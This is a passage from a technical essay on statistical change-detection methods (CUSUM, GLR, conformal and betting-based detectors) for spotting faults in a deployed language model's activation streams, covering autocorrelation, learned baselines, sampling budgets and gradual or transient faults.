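so the sum of n readings has a variance of about 3n instead of n.

Before a change, CUSUM's path is a series of excursions from zero. If the excursions are independent and each reaches the threshold h with probability p, a false alarm takes 1/p excursions on average, as *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) explains. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) bounds p by treating an excursion as a random walk with a downward drift. If e^(q × increment) averages at most 1 for some positive q, then p is at most e^(−qh).

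For independent readings and a shift of one standard deviation, the increments are x − 0.5 and q is 1. A threshold of 13.8 then gives a p of at most one in a million. With the autocorrelated readings, the total S_n after n steps has a mean of −n/2 and a variance of about 3n, so

E[exp(qS_n)] ≈ exp(n(3q²/2 − q/2)).

This equals 1 when q = 1/3. The false-alarm exponent is then a third of its original value, and p has risen to e^(−13.8/3), about 1 in 100.

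The formula leaves out constants. Including them raises the average run length to several hundred requests in a continuous-time approximation, and perhaps to a few thousand for separate readings. The operator would still get a false alarm every few minutes rather than at most one a day. The table repeats the calculation for other autocorrelations.

| Autocorrelation at lag one | Long-run variance | Run length at a threshold of 13.8, constants aside | Threshold that restores one million | Detection delay at that threshold |
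|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 81,000 | 16.9 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 10,000 | 20.7 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 100 | 41.4 | 83 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 5 | 124 | 249 |

Even an autocorrelation of 0.1, which is hard to see in a plot, makes false alarms about twelve times as frequent. Quality-control engineers have known about the problem for decades. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) reports that Johnson and Bagshaw proposed a correction to CUSUM's run length for AR(1) data in 1974.

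False alarms can also come in bursts, because the readings are often still high when the operator restarts the detector. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) warns that the time between false alarms then need not be exponentially distributed. A detector that averages one false alarm a day could raise ten on one day and none on the next nine.

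### Tokens, sessions and hours

Dependence is strongest between tokens in the same context. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that combinations of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current activation. This overstates how well an operator could forecast an activation, because they fitted each combination to the activation it was meant to explain. They also found that the autocorrelation changes with position in the text, so a model of the dependence that is correct at token 50 may be wrong at token 500.

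*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the autocorrelation of activations in five open models. The autocorrelation decayed more slowly in deeper layers, where learned features tend to stay active for more tokens. At long lags it levelled off above zero, because each text has its own average activation. Shuffling the activations across tokens within each text left only the correlation due to this average.

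Even a small text-wide component would cause frequent false alarms in a detector that reads every token. Suppose this component makes up a tenth of an activation's variance and the remaining noise is independent from token to token. In about 6% of requests, the text's average is then more than 0.5 above the overall mean, which is enough to make CUSUM's total climb throughout the request. With requests of 1,000 tokens, the operator would get at least one false alarm in about every twenty requests.

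Cagnetta and Acevedo remove the text-wide component by subtracting each text's mean from its activations. This suits their purpose, but it would erase a fault that shifts an activation at every token, because such a fault also shifts the mean. The operator can instead keep only the mean, which gives one score per request. In this example, the mean over 1,000 tokens contains about as much information about a lasting shift as ten independent tokens.

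Requests in the same session are also dependent, partly because tools and retrieved documents carry over from one step to the next, as Xie points out. If each session has five requests and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the long-run variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, the same as for the AR(1) stream.

A busy service interleaves many sessions, which partly protects a detector from correlation between messages in the same session. At a million requests a day, about 700 other requests arrive between two messages sent a minute apart by one user. In a detector tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, a false alarm typically builds up over about 28 requests, which would rarely include two from the same session. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, it builds up over about 2,760 requests, or four minutes, so several messages from one session can contribute. At 10,000 requests a day, the same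 two messages would be only about seven requests apart, so correlation within a session could cause false alarms even in a detector tuned to large shifts.

Daily cycles cause false alarms mainly in detectors set for small shifts. Suppose that office workers' requests raise a stream's mean by 0.06 standard deviations every morning. In a detector set for a shift of 0.1, each reading then adds 0.1 × 0.06 − 0.005 = 0.001 to the total on average, instead of subtracting 0.005. The total reaches 13.8 in about 13 minutes, so the operator gets a false alarm every working day. The same cycle would hardly affect a detector set for a shift of one standard deviation, because its total falls on average unless the mean rises by more than 0.5.

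### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold, which the operator can find by block resampling. The operator cuts baseline readings into blocks of consecutive readings, draws blocks at random, joins them into long artificial streams and runs the detector on those streams. If the average run length is too short, the operator raises the threshold and tries again. Drawing whole blocks preserves the autocorrelation inside them.

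The block length is hard to choose. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) notes that long blocks reproduce the autocorrelation well but represent the mean and variance of the data poorly. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) suggests matched blocks, which join more smoothly, for dependence over long periods. Blocks cannot reproduce a pattern missing from the sample, so a threshold based on Tuesday's traffic may fail on Saturday.

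Resampling controls false alarms but does not shorten the detection delay. At an autocorrelation of 0.5, the threshold has to triple, which triples the delay to 83 requests.

A second remedy is to model how each reading depends on earlier ones and monitor the prediction errors, or residuals. For the AR(1) stream, the residual is the reading minus half the previous one. These residuals are independent before the change, so the usual threshold applies again.

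But a model that predicts each reading from the previous one also adapts to the fault. Larsen and colleagues show that when the level of an AR(1) stream shifts, only the first residual moves by the full amount. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, later residuals move by half as much, because each prediction already includes the other half of the shift. The residuals' standard deviation is 0.87 times the stream's, so a shift of one standard deviation in the stream becomes a lasting shift of 0.58 standard deviations in the residuals. The information per reading is 0.58²/2, or about 0.17, and (log γ)/I is again 83 requests.

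Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, call the correlation "completely irrelevant" when a change affects only the constant term of an AR(1) process, since the likelihood ratio is then the same as for independent residuals. This seems to contradict the calculation above only because they fix the size of the shift in the residuals, whereas the calculation fixes it in the stream itself. An operator who knows that a fault moves an activation by one standard deviation needs the calculation based on the stream.

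The two remedies have the same delay because both are limited by the information in the readings. Positively autocorrelated readings partly repeat earlier ones. For a Gaussian stream, the information about a lasting shift in the mean is the value for independent readings divided by the long-run variance, and to first order no detector can recover more. If high readings tended to follow low ones, the long-run variance would be below 1 and the change would be easier to detect.

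Because neighboring readings are correlated, the operator can skip many of them with little added detection delay. Reading the AR(1) stream on every second request lengthens the delay only from 83 requests to 92, and reading it on every fourth lengthens it to 125. This would free half or three quarters of the readings for other streams. The operator still needs a slightly higher threshold, since readings four requests apart have a correlation of 0.06.

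Scoring whole sessions is less suitable when an alarm must be fast. In the example with five requests per session, the session average keeps all the information about a lasting shift. But if a session lasts ten minutes, about 7,000 requests arrive across all sessions before the operator can score it. An operator who reads only the first request of each session would detect a shift of one standard deviation after about 140 requests, or 12 seconds, but would miss a fault that appears only in long conversations.

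### When the traffic changes instead of the model

Suppose that an activation averages one standard deviation higher on requests with long documents, and a new customer raises the share of these requests from 5% to 15% of traffic. The activation's overall mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations. A CUSUM set for that shift, with a threshold of 13.8, would raise an alarm about four minutes later. The alarm would be correct, because the distribution of the stream has changed, but the operator was looking for a fault in the model, which has not changed.

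The joint distribution of inputs and readings is

P(input, reading) = P(input) × P(reading | input).

A change in traffic affects the first factor, and a change in the system affects the second.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two monitors to distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the relationship between input and outcome. The first tests only whether the inputs have changed. The second tests whether a prediction model's errors have become unusual. Once the first monitor detects new inputs, the second reweights the old data to resemble them. If the second raises an alarm while the first detects nothing, the relationship between input and outcome has probably changed.

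Their example is a model that predicts sepsis from patients' ages. If more young adults arrive, the monitor adapts without raising an alarm, because the old data include plenty of young adults. If the patients are much older than any in the old data, reweighting cannot correct for the change, and the monitor raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, even if the mix of patients' ages stays the same.

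An operator could treat an activation as the outcome and the request's length, language and customer as the input. However, the basic test assumes that the order of the data carries no information, an assumption Xie considers hard to justify for deployed language models. Dependence within sessions could still cause false alarms.

A simpler version is to predict each reading from the features of its request and monitor the difference. A fault in the model doesn't change features such as prompt length, so this prediction doesn't shift with the fault, as a prediction from the stream's own past would. It can also speed up detection. If an activation has a standard deviation of 1 and the features explain 75% of its variance, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. A shift of 1 is then two standard deviations instead of one, which quadruples the information per reading.

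When a fault makes the model's answers worse, users may rephrase their questions and try again, which changes the inputs. An alarm from the input monitor therefore doesn't rule out a fault in the model.

Replaying a fixed set of prompts avoids the problem because the inputs cannot change, and it also removes nearly all the ordinary variation. For example, an activation might have a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs of the same prompt and 1 between live requests. If the operator knows the activation's usual value for that prompt, a shift of 0.1 is two standard deviations, and about seven replays provide enough evidence for an alarm, compared with 2,760 live requests.

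The replays have to pass through the same servers as live traffic, and there must be enough of them to encounter a rare fault. The routing error of August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests at first. If an error affected that share of requests independently, 100 replays would have about a 55% chance of including an affected one.

### When dependence between streams helps

Dependence between streams does not by itself invalidate the threshold for the largest of K CUSUMs, as long as each stream is independent over time. Procedures that add up many streams are more sensitive to this dependence. If every pair among 10,000 streams has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of their sum is about 100 times as large as it would be if they were independent. One unusual request can then raise the total enough to trigger an alarm.

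Correlation between activations helps detection most when a fault breaks their usual pattern, and hurts it when the fault resembles ordinary variation. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.9 and a fault shifts one of them by one standard deviation. The operator can use the unaffected activation to predict the other, which removes 81% of its variance and raises the information from 0.5 to 2.6 per pair of readings. If the fault shifts both activations by one standard deviation in the same direction, the pair provides only 0.53, compared with 1.0 if they were independent.

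Correlation also lets an operator with a limited budget estimate unread streams from the ones just read. *Partially Observable Multi-Sensor Sequential Change Detection* (Zhang and Hoi, 2019) does this and uses a bandit rule to choose which sensors to read. *Partially Observable Online Change Detection via Smooth-Sparse Decomposition* argues that this method takes too much computation for large systems and requires a known covariance matrix. It instead models the data as normal and abnormal patterns, which can also be used to estimate unread streams. Each pattern covers many streams, so a few readings can be enough to estimate its strength and therefore its contribution to the unread streams.

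That model still treats successive noise terms as independent. Xu, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Partially-Observable Sequential Change-Point Detection for Autocorrelated Data via Upper Confidence Region*, handle both kinds of dependence with a state-space model. A small number of hidden variables evolve over time, each step depending on the last, and every stream is a noisy mixture of them. The detector repeats four steps:

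1. Predict the chosen streams from the current estimate of the hidden variables.
2. Read those streams and use the prediction errors to update the estimate. This is a Kalman filter that uses only the observed streams.
3. Test whether recent prediction errors fit a constant push on the hidden variables better than no change.
4. Choose the next streams to be as informative as possible under an optimistic estimate of that push.

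The push accumulates and spreads from one hidden variable to another, so the operator may detect it without reading the stream where it began. As with FAST, comparing every possible set of streams would be impractical, but choosing the streams one at a time takes only about q × K evaluations, or 100,000 in the running example. In simulations with ten streams, this shortcut had little effect on the detection delay.

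Xu and colleagues compared the method with seven others, most of which ignored autocorrelation, at an average run length of 200. The method had the shortest delays overall, and its advantage was greatest for small changes and small budgets. A version that used the same statistical model but chose streams at random did much worse. The simulated data came from the model the method assumes, which favored it, so sensor data from a milling machine were a fairer test. With two of six variables observed at a time, the method again detected changes much sooner than the others, especially in the operating condition with the strongest autocorrelation.

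Monitoring six sensors on one machine is a much smaller problem than monitoring 10,000 activations. These methods also help with the search only if the fault spreads to streams the operator is reading. If the fault shifts exactly one activation, the operator can use other streams to estimate what that activation would normally be, but not to detect that it has changed. The operator still needs about 500 requests on average to read the affected stream for the first time.

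### What the sampling rules lose

Dependence over time slows the search when a rule stays on suspicious streams. Suppose the cyclic rule gets a first reading of 1.5 from an unaffected AR(1) stream. If readings were independent, the next one would lower the total by 0.5 on average. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, it raises the total by 0.25 on average, so the operator stays longer on the unaffected stream.

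On the affected stream, consecutive readings provide only a third of the information that independent ones would. An operator with three suspicious streams could read them in turn, so that readings of any one stream are three requests apart. The information per reading would then rise from 0.17 to 0.39. Neither the cyclic rule nor TSSRP deliberately spaces readings this way, because both assume that a stream's next reading is equally informative whenever it comes. Positive autocorrelation also makes UCB-CUSUM's averages less certain than the rule assumes, because its exploration term uses the variance of a single reading.

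The operator can restore the guarantees on average run length by computing each likelihood ratio from the conditional distribution given the earlier readings. For the AR(1) stream, if the last reading was x and came k requests ago, the next reading has a baseline mean of 0.5^k × x and a variance of 1 − 0.25^k. For example, a reading of 1.6 three requests ago gives a mean of 0.2. Given the earlier readings, each ratio then has an expected value of 1 when there is no drift, whatever order the operator reads the streams in. If the streams are also correlated with each other, the conditional distribution has to include the other streams' readings, and the operator can no longer update each stream with one or two stored numbers.

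## When the baseline has to be learned

The calculations so far assume that the operator knows each stream's baseline exactly. In practice, the operator estimates it from reference readings taken while the model is presumably healthy and treats the estimate as exact.

### How a small error causes false alarms

Suppose the operator averages n independent reference readings of a stream. The error in the estimated mean is then Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√n. If the estimate is too low by e, every new reading looks too high by e, and before any change CUSUM's total moves by an average of

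μe − μ²/2 = μ(e − μ/2)

per reading, where μ is the shift the operator is looking for. When e exceeds μ/2, the total climbs even though nothing has changed. The probability of such an error is Φ(−μ√n/2).

For a shift of 0.1 and 400 reference readings, the error in the estimated baseline has a standard deviation of 0.05, half the shift. Out of 10,000 streams, about 1,600 (16%) have an estimate that is too low by at least 0.05, so their totals tend to rise even without a shift. Another 1,600 have an estimate that is too high by at least 0.05. Their totals tend to fall even after a real shift of 0.1, so the operator would probably miss it. With 10,000 reference readings, the standard deviation is 0.01, so an error of 0.05 is five standard deviations, and the chance that a given stream's total drifts upward without a shift is about 3 in 10 million.

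Smaller errors also matter, because an error of e multiplies the false-alarm exponent by 1 − 2e/μ, by the same argument as for autocorrelated readings. The table shows the effect on 10,000 CUSUMs with a threshold of 23.0 and a shift of 0.1. The calculations use a continuous-time approximation and typical estimation errors.

| Reference readings per stream | Streams that drift upward | Average run length, all streams read | Time to collect, ten streams per request |
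|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,600 | Under 2,000 requests | 10 hours |
| 10,000 | Almost certainly none | 200,000 requests | 10 days |
| 100,000 | None | 80 million requests | 100 days |
| Baseline known exactly | None | 200 million requests | – |

Estimating the baseline from even 10,000 reference readings per stream cuts the average run length about a thousandfold, to well below the target of one million. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation requires only a hundredth as many reference readings as detecting the smaller shift, so 1,000 per stream would be enough, and collecting them takes a day. If the readings were autocorrelated, the number required would rise in proportion to their long-run variance.

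*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) demonstrates the problem on a CUSUM designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation, with an average run length of 100 if the mean is known. Estimation error still had a substantial effect with 1,000 reference readings. By the approximation above, a typical error in the harmful direction shortens the average run length to about 86. At a threshold of 23.0, the same error would cut the average run length to a quarter of its value with a known mean.

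Gandy and Kvaløy show that choosing the threshold to give the right run length on average over all possible estimates makes short run lengths more common than with no correction. Estimates that are too high produce enormous run lengths, which pull up the average and so lower the chosen threshold. Gandy and Kvaløy instead resample the reference data many times to find how far the threshold could fall short, then add a margin that covers 90% of the cases. In their simulations, this lengthened the detection delay only modestly. An operator with 10,000 streams would need a much larger margin, because a 10% failure rate leaves 1,000 streams with too low a threshold.

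The operator also has to estimate the baseline's spread. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) finds that, in a chart for monitoring variance, smaller reference samples make very early false alarms more likely. Wider alarm limits prevent these false alarms but slow detection.

### Sampling rules that chase estimation error

A limited budget makes a poor baseline more harmful, because the sampling rules favor streams with high scores. With 400 reference readings per stream and a shift of 0.1, estimation error makes the totals of 1,600 unaffected streams climb along with that of the one affected stream. The cyclic rule would tend to settle on one of those 1,600, and TSSRP would choose all ten of its streams from them.

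The operator could keep updating each baseline during monitoring. Extra readings of a suspicious stream would then correct its estimate, but if the stream had changed, they would also absorb the change into the baseline. Streams whose baseline estimates are too high look quiet, so an adaptive rule rarely samples them and the errors persist. The operator is also most likely to miss a fault in these streams.

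It is safer to collect the reference readings in strict rotation, so that every stream gets the same number, and then switch to an adaptive rule.

### Generalized likelihood ratios with both sides unknown

A generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) can do without a separate reference period. It splits a stream's record at every possible change point, fits one mean to the readings before the split and another to those after it, and measures how much better two means fit than one. For Gaussian readings with s before the split and m after it, the improvement is

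½ × sm/(s + m) × (difference between the two means)².

The statistic is the largest improvement over all splits. If the baseline were known, m would replace sm/(s + m). Because sm/(s + m) is always less than s, the evidence levels off at about sμ²/2, however long the operator watches after the change. For a shift of 0.1 and 400 baseline readings, that limit is 2, far below a threshold of 23. With 10,000 baseline readings, detection takes about 8,500 readings after the change, compared with 4,600 for a known baseline. With 100,000, it takes about 4,800. These figures are slightly optimistic, because a GLR also fits noise and needs a somewhat higher threshold.

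Estimating the rates before and after a change can still be better than assuming a wrong baseline. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) compares such a method with a CUSUM whose assumed rates were both 0.1 too high. For example, the CUSUM assumed a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 when the real rise was from 0.3 to 0.6. It did substantially worse at every rate tested.

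Huang and colleagues adapt the GLR to a limited budget by substituting it for the separate CUSUMs in UCB-CUSUM. A stream's reward is its GLR, computed from all its readings so far and divided by their number. The exploration bonus depends on how much the GLR has varied from reading to reading. The periodic restarts still erase the averages and bonuses, but the operator keeps the readings. In a simulation with ten streams of values between 0 and 1, all the means started at 0.01, then two rose by 0.04 and one by 0.19. The procedure detected the change much sooner than strict rotation with the same statistic, and its advantage grew with the average run length.

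Huang and colleagues leave the theory to future work, so the procedure has no proven run length or delay. Its reward also depends on how often the operator has read a stream. Before a change, the GLR stays at a few units regardless of the record's length, so dividing it by the number of readings favors streams with short records. This sends the operator back to neglected streams, but it also ranks those streams highly just because their baselines are poorly estimated.

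### Ranks and conformal martingales

A monitor can avoid estimating the baseline by using ranks. If a stream's readings are i.i.d., the newest is equally likely to be the highest so far, the second highest or any other rank, whatever the distribution. The conformal p-value, p, is the share of readings so far that are at least as high as the newest, with a random adjustment that breaks ties and makes p continuous. Before a change, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

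A conformal test martingale is the wealth of a gambler who bets on these p-values. The operator chooses a function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, and multiplies the stake by f(p) after each reading. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024), in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, derive a suitable function for an upward Gaussian shift:

f(p) = exp(μΦ⁻¹(1 − p) − μ²/2).

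The betting function f converts the rank back into a Gaussian reading and takes its likelihood ratio. For μ = 1, a p-value of 0.025 becomes a reading of 1.96, which multiplies the stake by 4.3. The operator then runs CUSUM on log f(p).

Vovk and colleagues prove that, before a change, this product has exactly the same distribution as the ordinary likelihood ratio with a known baseline. Thresholds calibrated for ordinary CUSUM therefore give the right average run length for any i.i.d. baseline, even after only a few readings.

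Learning the baseline makes drift harder to detect because readings taken after the change join the comparison pool and gradually come to look normal. Vovk and colleagues call this decay. After a small shift of size μ, with s baseline readings and m new ones in the pool, the next reading exceeds the pool's average by only μs/(s + m) on average. The average gain per reading is then μ²s/(s + m) − μ²/2, which falls to zero when m = s, with a total gain of only about 0.19μ²s. In one of their experiments the mean rose by 0.2 after 1,000 readings, so the expected gain was about 7.7, too little to reach a threshold of 13.8. For a shift of 0.1 and a threshold of 23, the operator would need about 12,000 baseline readings.

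A bet on the wrong kind of change can also cause long delays. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the operator bets on high readings but the change makes middling ones more common. If the change comes after √γ readings, where γ is the average run length, the delay is at least proportional to √γ instead of log γ. When γ is one million, √γ is 1,000 and log γ is 13.8. Dividing the stake among several bets at the start doesn't solve the problem, because the right bet may have lost almost all its money before the change.

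Their own detector places a new set of bets at every reading and learns from recent readings which ranks have become more common. As γ and the number of baseline readings grow, its delay approaches (log γ)/I, even though the operator knows neither distribution. However, the algorithm updates about t²/2 products at the t-th reading, or half a million at the thousandth reading of a single stream, so an operator would have to simplify it considerably before running it on 10,000 streams.

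Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove a limit on every detector that has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the baseline. For any fixed number of readings before the change, there are some changes that such a detector has little more than a 5% chance of ever catching. If the change comes after 400 readings, only those 400 distinguish the stream from one that always followed the new distribution, and waiting longer adds no more readings from before the change. The theorem doesn't cover detectors that allow occasional false alarms, but they have just as little information about the old baseline.

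### E-detectors

An e-detector replaces the likelihood ratio with a betting score L whose expected value, given the past readings, is at most 1 under every baseline the operator considers possible. The Shiryaev-Roberts update is still R = (1 + R) × L, and a threshold of γ still guarantees an average run length of at least γ. Shin and colleagues do not require the readings to be independent or identically distributed, as long as the limit on the expected value holds.

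For readings between 0 and 1 with a baseline mean of at most b, one such score is

L = 1 + λ(x − b),

where λ is a positive number small enough to keep L from going negative. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. Shin and colleagues used the same idea, with a more elaborate score, to monitor the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins. They assumed only that margins never exceeded 80 points and that the team's average was at most −1 before any improvement. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

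The guarantee holds only if the baseline rate is at most b, and setting b higher to be safe lengthens the delay. Suppose the refusal rate rises to 4%. If the operator is certain that the baseline rate was at most 2%, the best λ makes L equal to the likelihood ratio, and detection takes about 1,700 requests. It takes about 8,900 if the operator can only be certain that the baseline was at most 3%.

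Activations have no natural limit, so the operator has to set one slightly above each estimated mean. With a margin of 4.5 standard errors, there is about a 97% chance that all 10,000 true means are below their limits. After 10,000 reference readings the margin is 0.045, so a shift of 0.1 counts as only 0.055. If the activations are Gaussian, detecting that shift then takes about 15,000 readings instead of 4,600. With 100,000 reference readings, it takes about 6,300.

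If the size of the change is also unknown, the operator can average several e-detectors, and the average is still an e-detector. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number needed depends on the threshold and on how far the possible changes are from the baseline.

### Monitoring by betting

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, extend e-detectors to text and images, for which neither the baseline nor the kind of change is known. Their detector keeps learning what to look for. For each new item it does the following:

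1. Estimate from past items when a change may have occurred, and train a classifier to distinguish items before that time from items after it.
2. Score the new item with the classifier, and subtract the average score of m calibration items collected before monitoring began. Call the difference r.
3. Update the wealth M to (1 + M) × (1 + 0.5r), and raise an alarm when it reaches the target run length.

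The classifier can change at every step, as long as it is never trained on the new item or the calibration items. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length meets the target as m grows without limit.

They tested three versions of the detector. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or image, and another used sparse autoencoder features of the embeddings. The third used yes-or-no questions that a language model proposed and answered, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance. They also tested an ensemble that averaged the embedding and question detectors. Every detector had 30 calibration items.

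| Data | Change | Items before and after | Fastest detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | 50 and 300 | Questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | 50 and 300 | Ensemble, then questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | 50 and 300 | Ensemble, then questions |
| Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes | The vendor updates its model | 100 and 150 | Ensemble and embeddings |

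The clinical notes are the most relevant test because the change was a real model update at a rheumatology department. All the adaptive detectors detected it substantially faster than the fixed-score detectors, which used the conformal Shiryaev-Roberts procedure from *Retrain or not retrain* (2021). The questions also helped explain the change, showing that clinicians less often had to remove redundant material or restructure the draft after the update.

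In the restaurant test, one fixed detector scored reviews by their similarity to a written description of the correct change, but it was slow to detect it. An operator who knows what will change therefore still needs to find the right direction among the embeddings. The question detector found the right concept by itself, but it cost a median of $13.59 per stream of clinical notes, or about five cents per note.

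Zhou and colleagues checked false alarms on 2,000 simulated streams for each setting, with 10 to 1,000 calibration items. The average run length met the target in every setting except the one with only 10 calibration items and the highest target, 10,000. They conclude that 30 calibration items can be enough.

That conclusion probably doesn't extend to a target of one million, for the reason Gandy and Kvaløy give. In the simulations with a fixed score, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.22, so an average over 30 items is typically wrong by about 0.04. If the average is too low by that much, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.014 per item even when there is no drift, and the wealth passes one million in under 1,000 items. About one calibration set in six gives an average at least that far below the true value. The average run length can still meet the target, because sets that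 give too high an average hardly ever cause a false alarm. The problem was small at the thresholds of around 300 in the experiments, but by the same reasoning as for CUSUM, a target of one million would require tens of thousands of calibration items.

### Unknown baseline or unknown change

For internal activations, an unknown baseline is a more serious problem than an unknown post-change distribution. If the operator knows the baseline but guesses the wrong shift, the likelihood ratio still has an expected value of 1 before the change, so the false-alarm guarantee holds and only the detection delay gets worse. The operator can limit that delay by running five CUSUMs per stream, set for shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. These capture at least 75% of the information about any upward shift between 0.1 and 3.2, and they raise the threshold by only log 5, or 1.6. A wrong baseline, however,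 invalidates the guarantee, and it can do so in thousands of unaffected streams at once.

Kartzman and colleagues justify assuming a known baseline by arguing that abundant pre-change data is usually available. This is reasonable for an operator who reads all 10,000 activations on every request, since collecting 100,000 reference readings of each would take only 2.4 hours. An operator who reads ten per request would need 100 days, and any model update in that time could shift the baselines and force the operator to start over.

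For a shift of one standard deviation, however, a day of reference readings is enough even at ten streams per request. The operator then loses more time by not knowing which activation will change than by having to learn the baseline.

Collecting the baseline readings quickly is also risky when the shift is small. A baseline from 2.4 hours of night traffic would miss the daily cycle, so office workers' requests could cause a false alarm every morning, no matter how many readings the operator took that night.

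## Gradual, brief and reactive changes

The delays calculated so far are for a change that is abrupt, lasts until the alarm and does not depend on which streams the operator reads. Real faults can break each of these conditions.

### Slow drift

Suppose a stream's mean rises by c standard deviations per request. After n requests it has moved by cn, so the nth reading provides c²n²/2 of information, and the total so far is about c²n³/6. The evidence grows with the cube of time. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that, to first order, the shortest possible delay is the time this total takes to reach log γ. For a steady rise, that is

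n = (6 log γ / c²)^(1/3).

With c = 0.001 and γ = 1,000,000, an operator who reads the affected stream on every request needs 436 requests to detect the drift. By then the mean has risen by 0.44 standard deviations. An abrupt shift of that size would take a third as long to detect.

Detection delay depends less on the speed of a drift than on the size of an abrupt shift. Halving the drift rate c lengthens the delay by 59%, whereas halving the size of an abrupt shift quadruples it. Even a drift of one standard deviation per day (c = 0.000001) takes only 43,600 requests to detect, or about an hour.

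CUSUM's simple update does not work for a growing change. It relies on the operator being able to discard a possible starting time for good once a later one fits better, as is the case for an abrupt change, but when the change grows, a large new reading can make an early start plausible again. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the mean starts at 1 and grows exponentially, and the readings are 1, 0 and 10. After two readings, the best-fitting start is the second, but after the third it moves back to the first. The operator therefore has to compare many starting times at every step, within a window at least as long as the expected delay.

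This extra work gains little for a steady rise. An ordinary CUSUM set for a shift of μ starts to climb once the mean has risen by μ/2. With the best choice of μ, it reaches the threshold only about 4% later than the time given by the formula above. The operator doesn't know the best μ, but the five CUSUMs set for shifts from 0.1 to 1.6 would take about 480 requests instead of 436. For the drift of one standard deviation per day, they would take 68,000 instead of 43,600, because even the smallest setting, 0.1, is too large.

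A detector designed for drift is more useful for diagnosis. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring* describes one that estimates the start time and rate of the drift when it raises an alarm. The operator could compare the estimated start time with a log of recent updates.

A limited budget also lengthens the detection delay proportionally less when the change is gradual. Reading 10,000 streams ten at a time in strict rotation cuts the information about each stream a thousandfold, but the delay grows only tenfold, the cube root of 1,000. For c = 0.001, the delay rises from about 520 requests when all streams are read to about 5,200.

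### Baselines that follow the drift

These figures assume a fixed baseline. Many operators would rather update the baseline continually, so that ordinary changes in traffic don't cause false alarms. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) warns that a detector which keeps refitting its model can gradually lose the correct baseline, because it fits the early part of the drift as if it were normal. The detector then catches the drift late or misses it entirely.

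For example, suppose the baseline is a weighted average of past readings that gives each new reading a weight of 1/M, so its memory is M readings. When the stream drifts steadily by c per reading, the baseline's lag settles at cM. With a million readings per day, a drift of one standard deviation per day and a memory of 10,000 readings, the lag is 0.01 standard deviations. Each reading then lowers the statistic of a CUSUM set for a shift of 0.1 by 0.004 on average, so the CUSUM will probably miss the drift even after the mean has moved by several standard deviations.

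A longer memory makes slower drift detectable but adapts more slowly to changes in traffic. An operator who reads every stream could instead compare each reading with the average for the same hour of the previous day. This removes a regular daily cycle and leaves a difference equal to one day's drift, which is one standard deviation in this example. A drift a hundred times slower would produce a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations, so the operator also needs a second detector with a baseline that never updates. Running both detectors raises each threshold by only log 2.

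### Faults that end before the search does

Some faults arrive in stages and then disappear. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (2017) models the arrival as a series of phases with known distributions but unknown lengths. The routing error of August 2025 roughly fits this model. It affected 0.8% of requests for 24 days, then a growing share that peaked at 16% for one hour.

Suppose the same fault occurs in the running example and raises one activation by one standard deviation on each misrouted request. In the first phase, the activation's overall mean rises by 0.008 standard deviations. An operator who knew which activation to read would need about 10 hours to detect this. An operator reading ten of 10,000 streams with the cyclic rule would need about 31 days for the search alone, a week longer than the phase lasted. At the peak, the search would take about two hours, but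 the peak lasted only one hour.

Average delay is a poor measure for such faults because an operator who misses one may never detect it. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) proposes maximizing the probability of an alarm within a useful period of d readings, for the worst possible change point:

min over ν of P_ν(T < ν + d | T ≥ ν).

The required average run length stays the same. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) notes that practitioners often care about this probability even when the change is permanent.

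Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, study which stopping rule is best by this standard. Their statistic is a truncated Shiryaev-Roberts sum that includes only the products of likelihood ratios starting within the last d readings. If d = 1, only the latest likelihood ratio remains, and the best rule is Shewhart's, which tests each reading separately. With the threshold of 4.75, even this rule would catch a shift of one standard deviation only once in 11,300 attempts.

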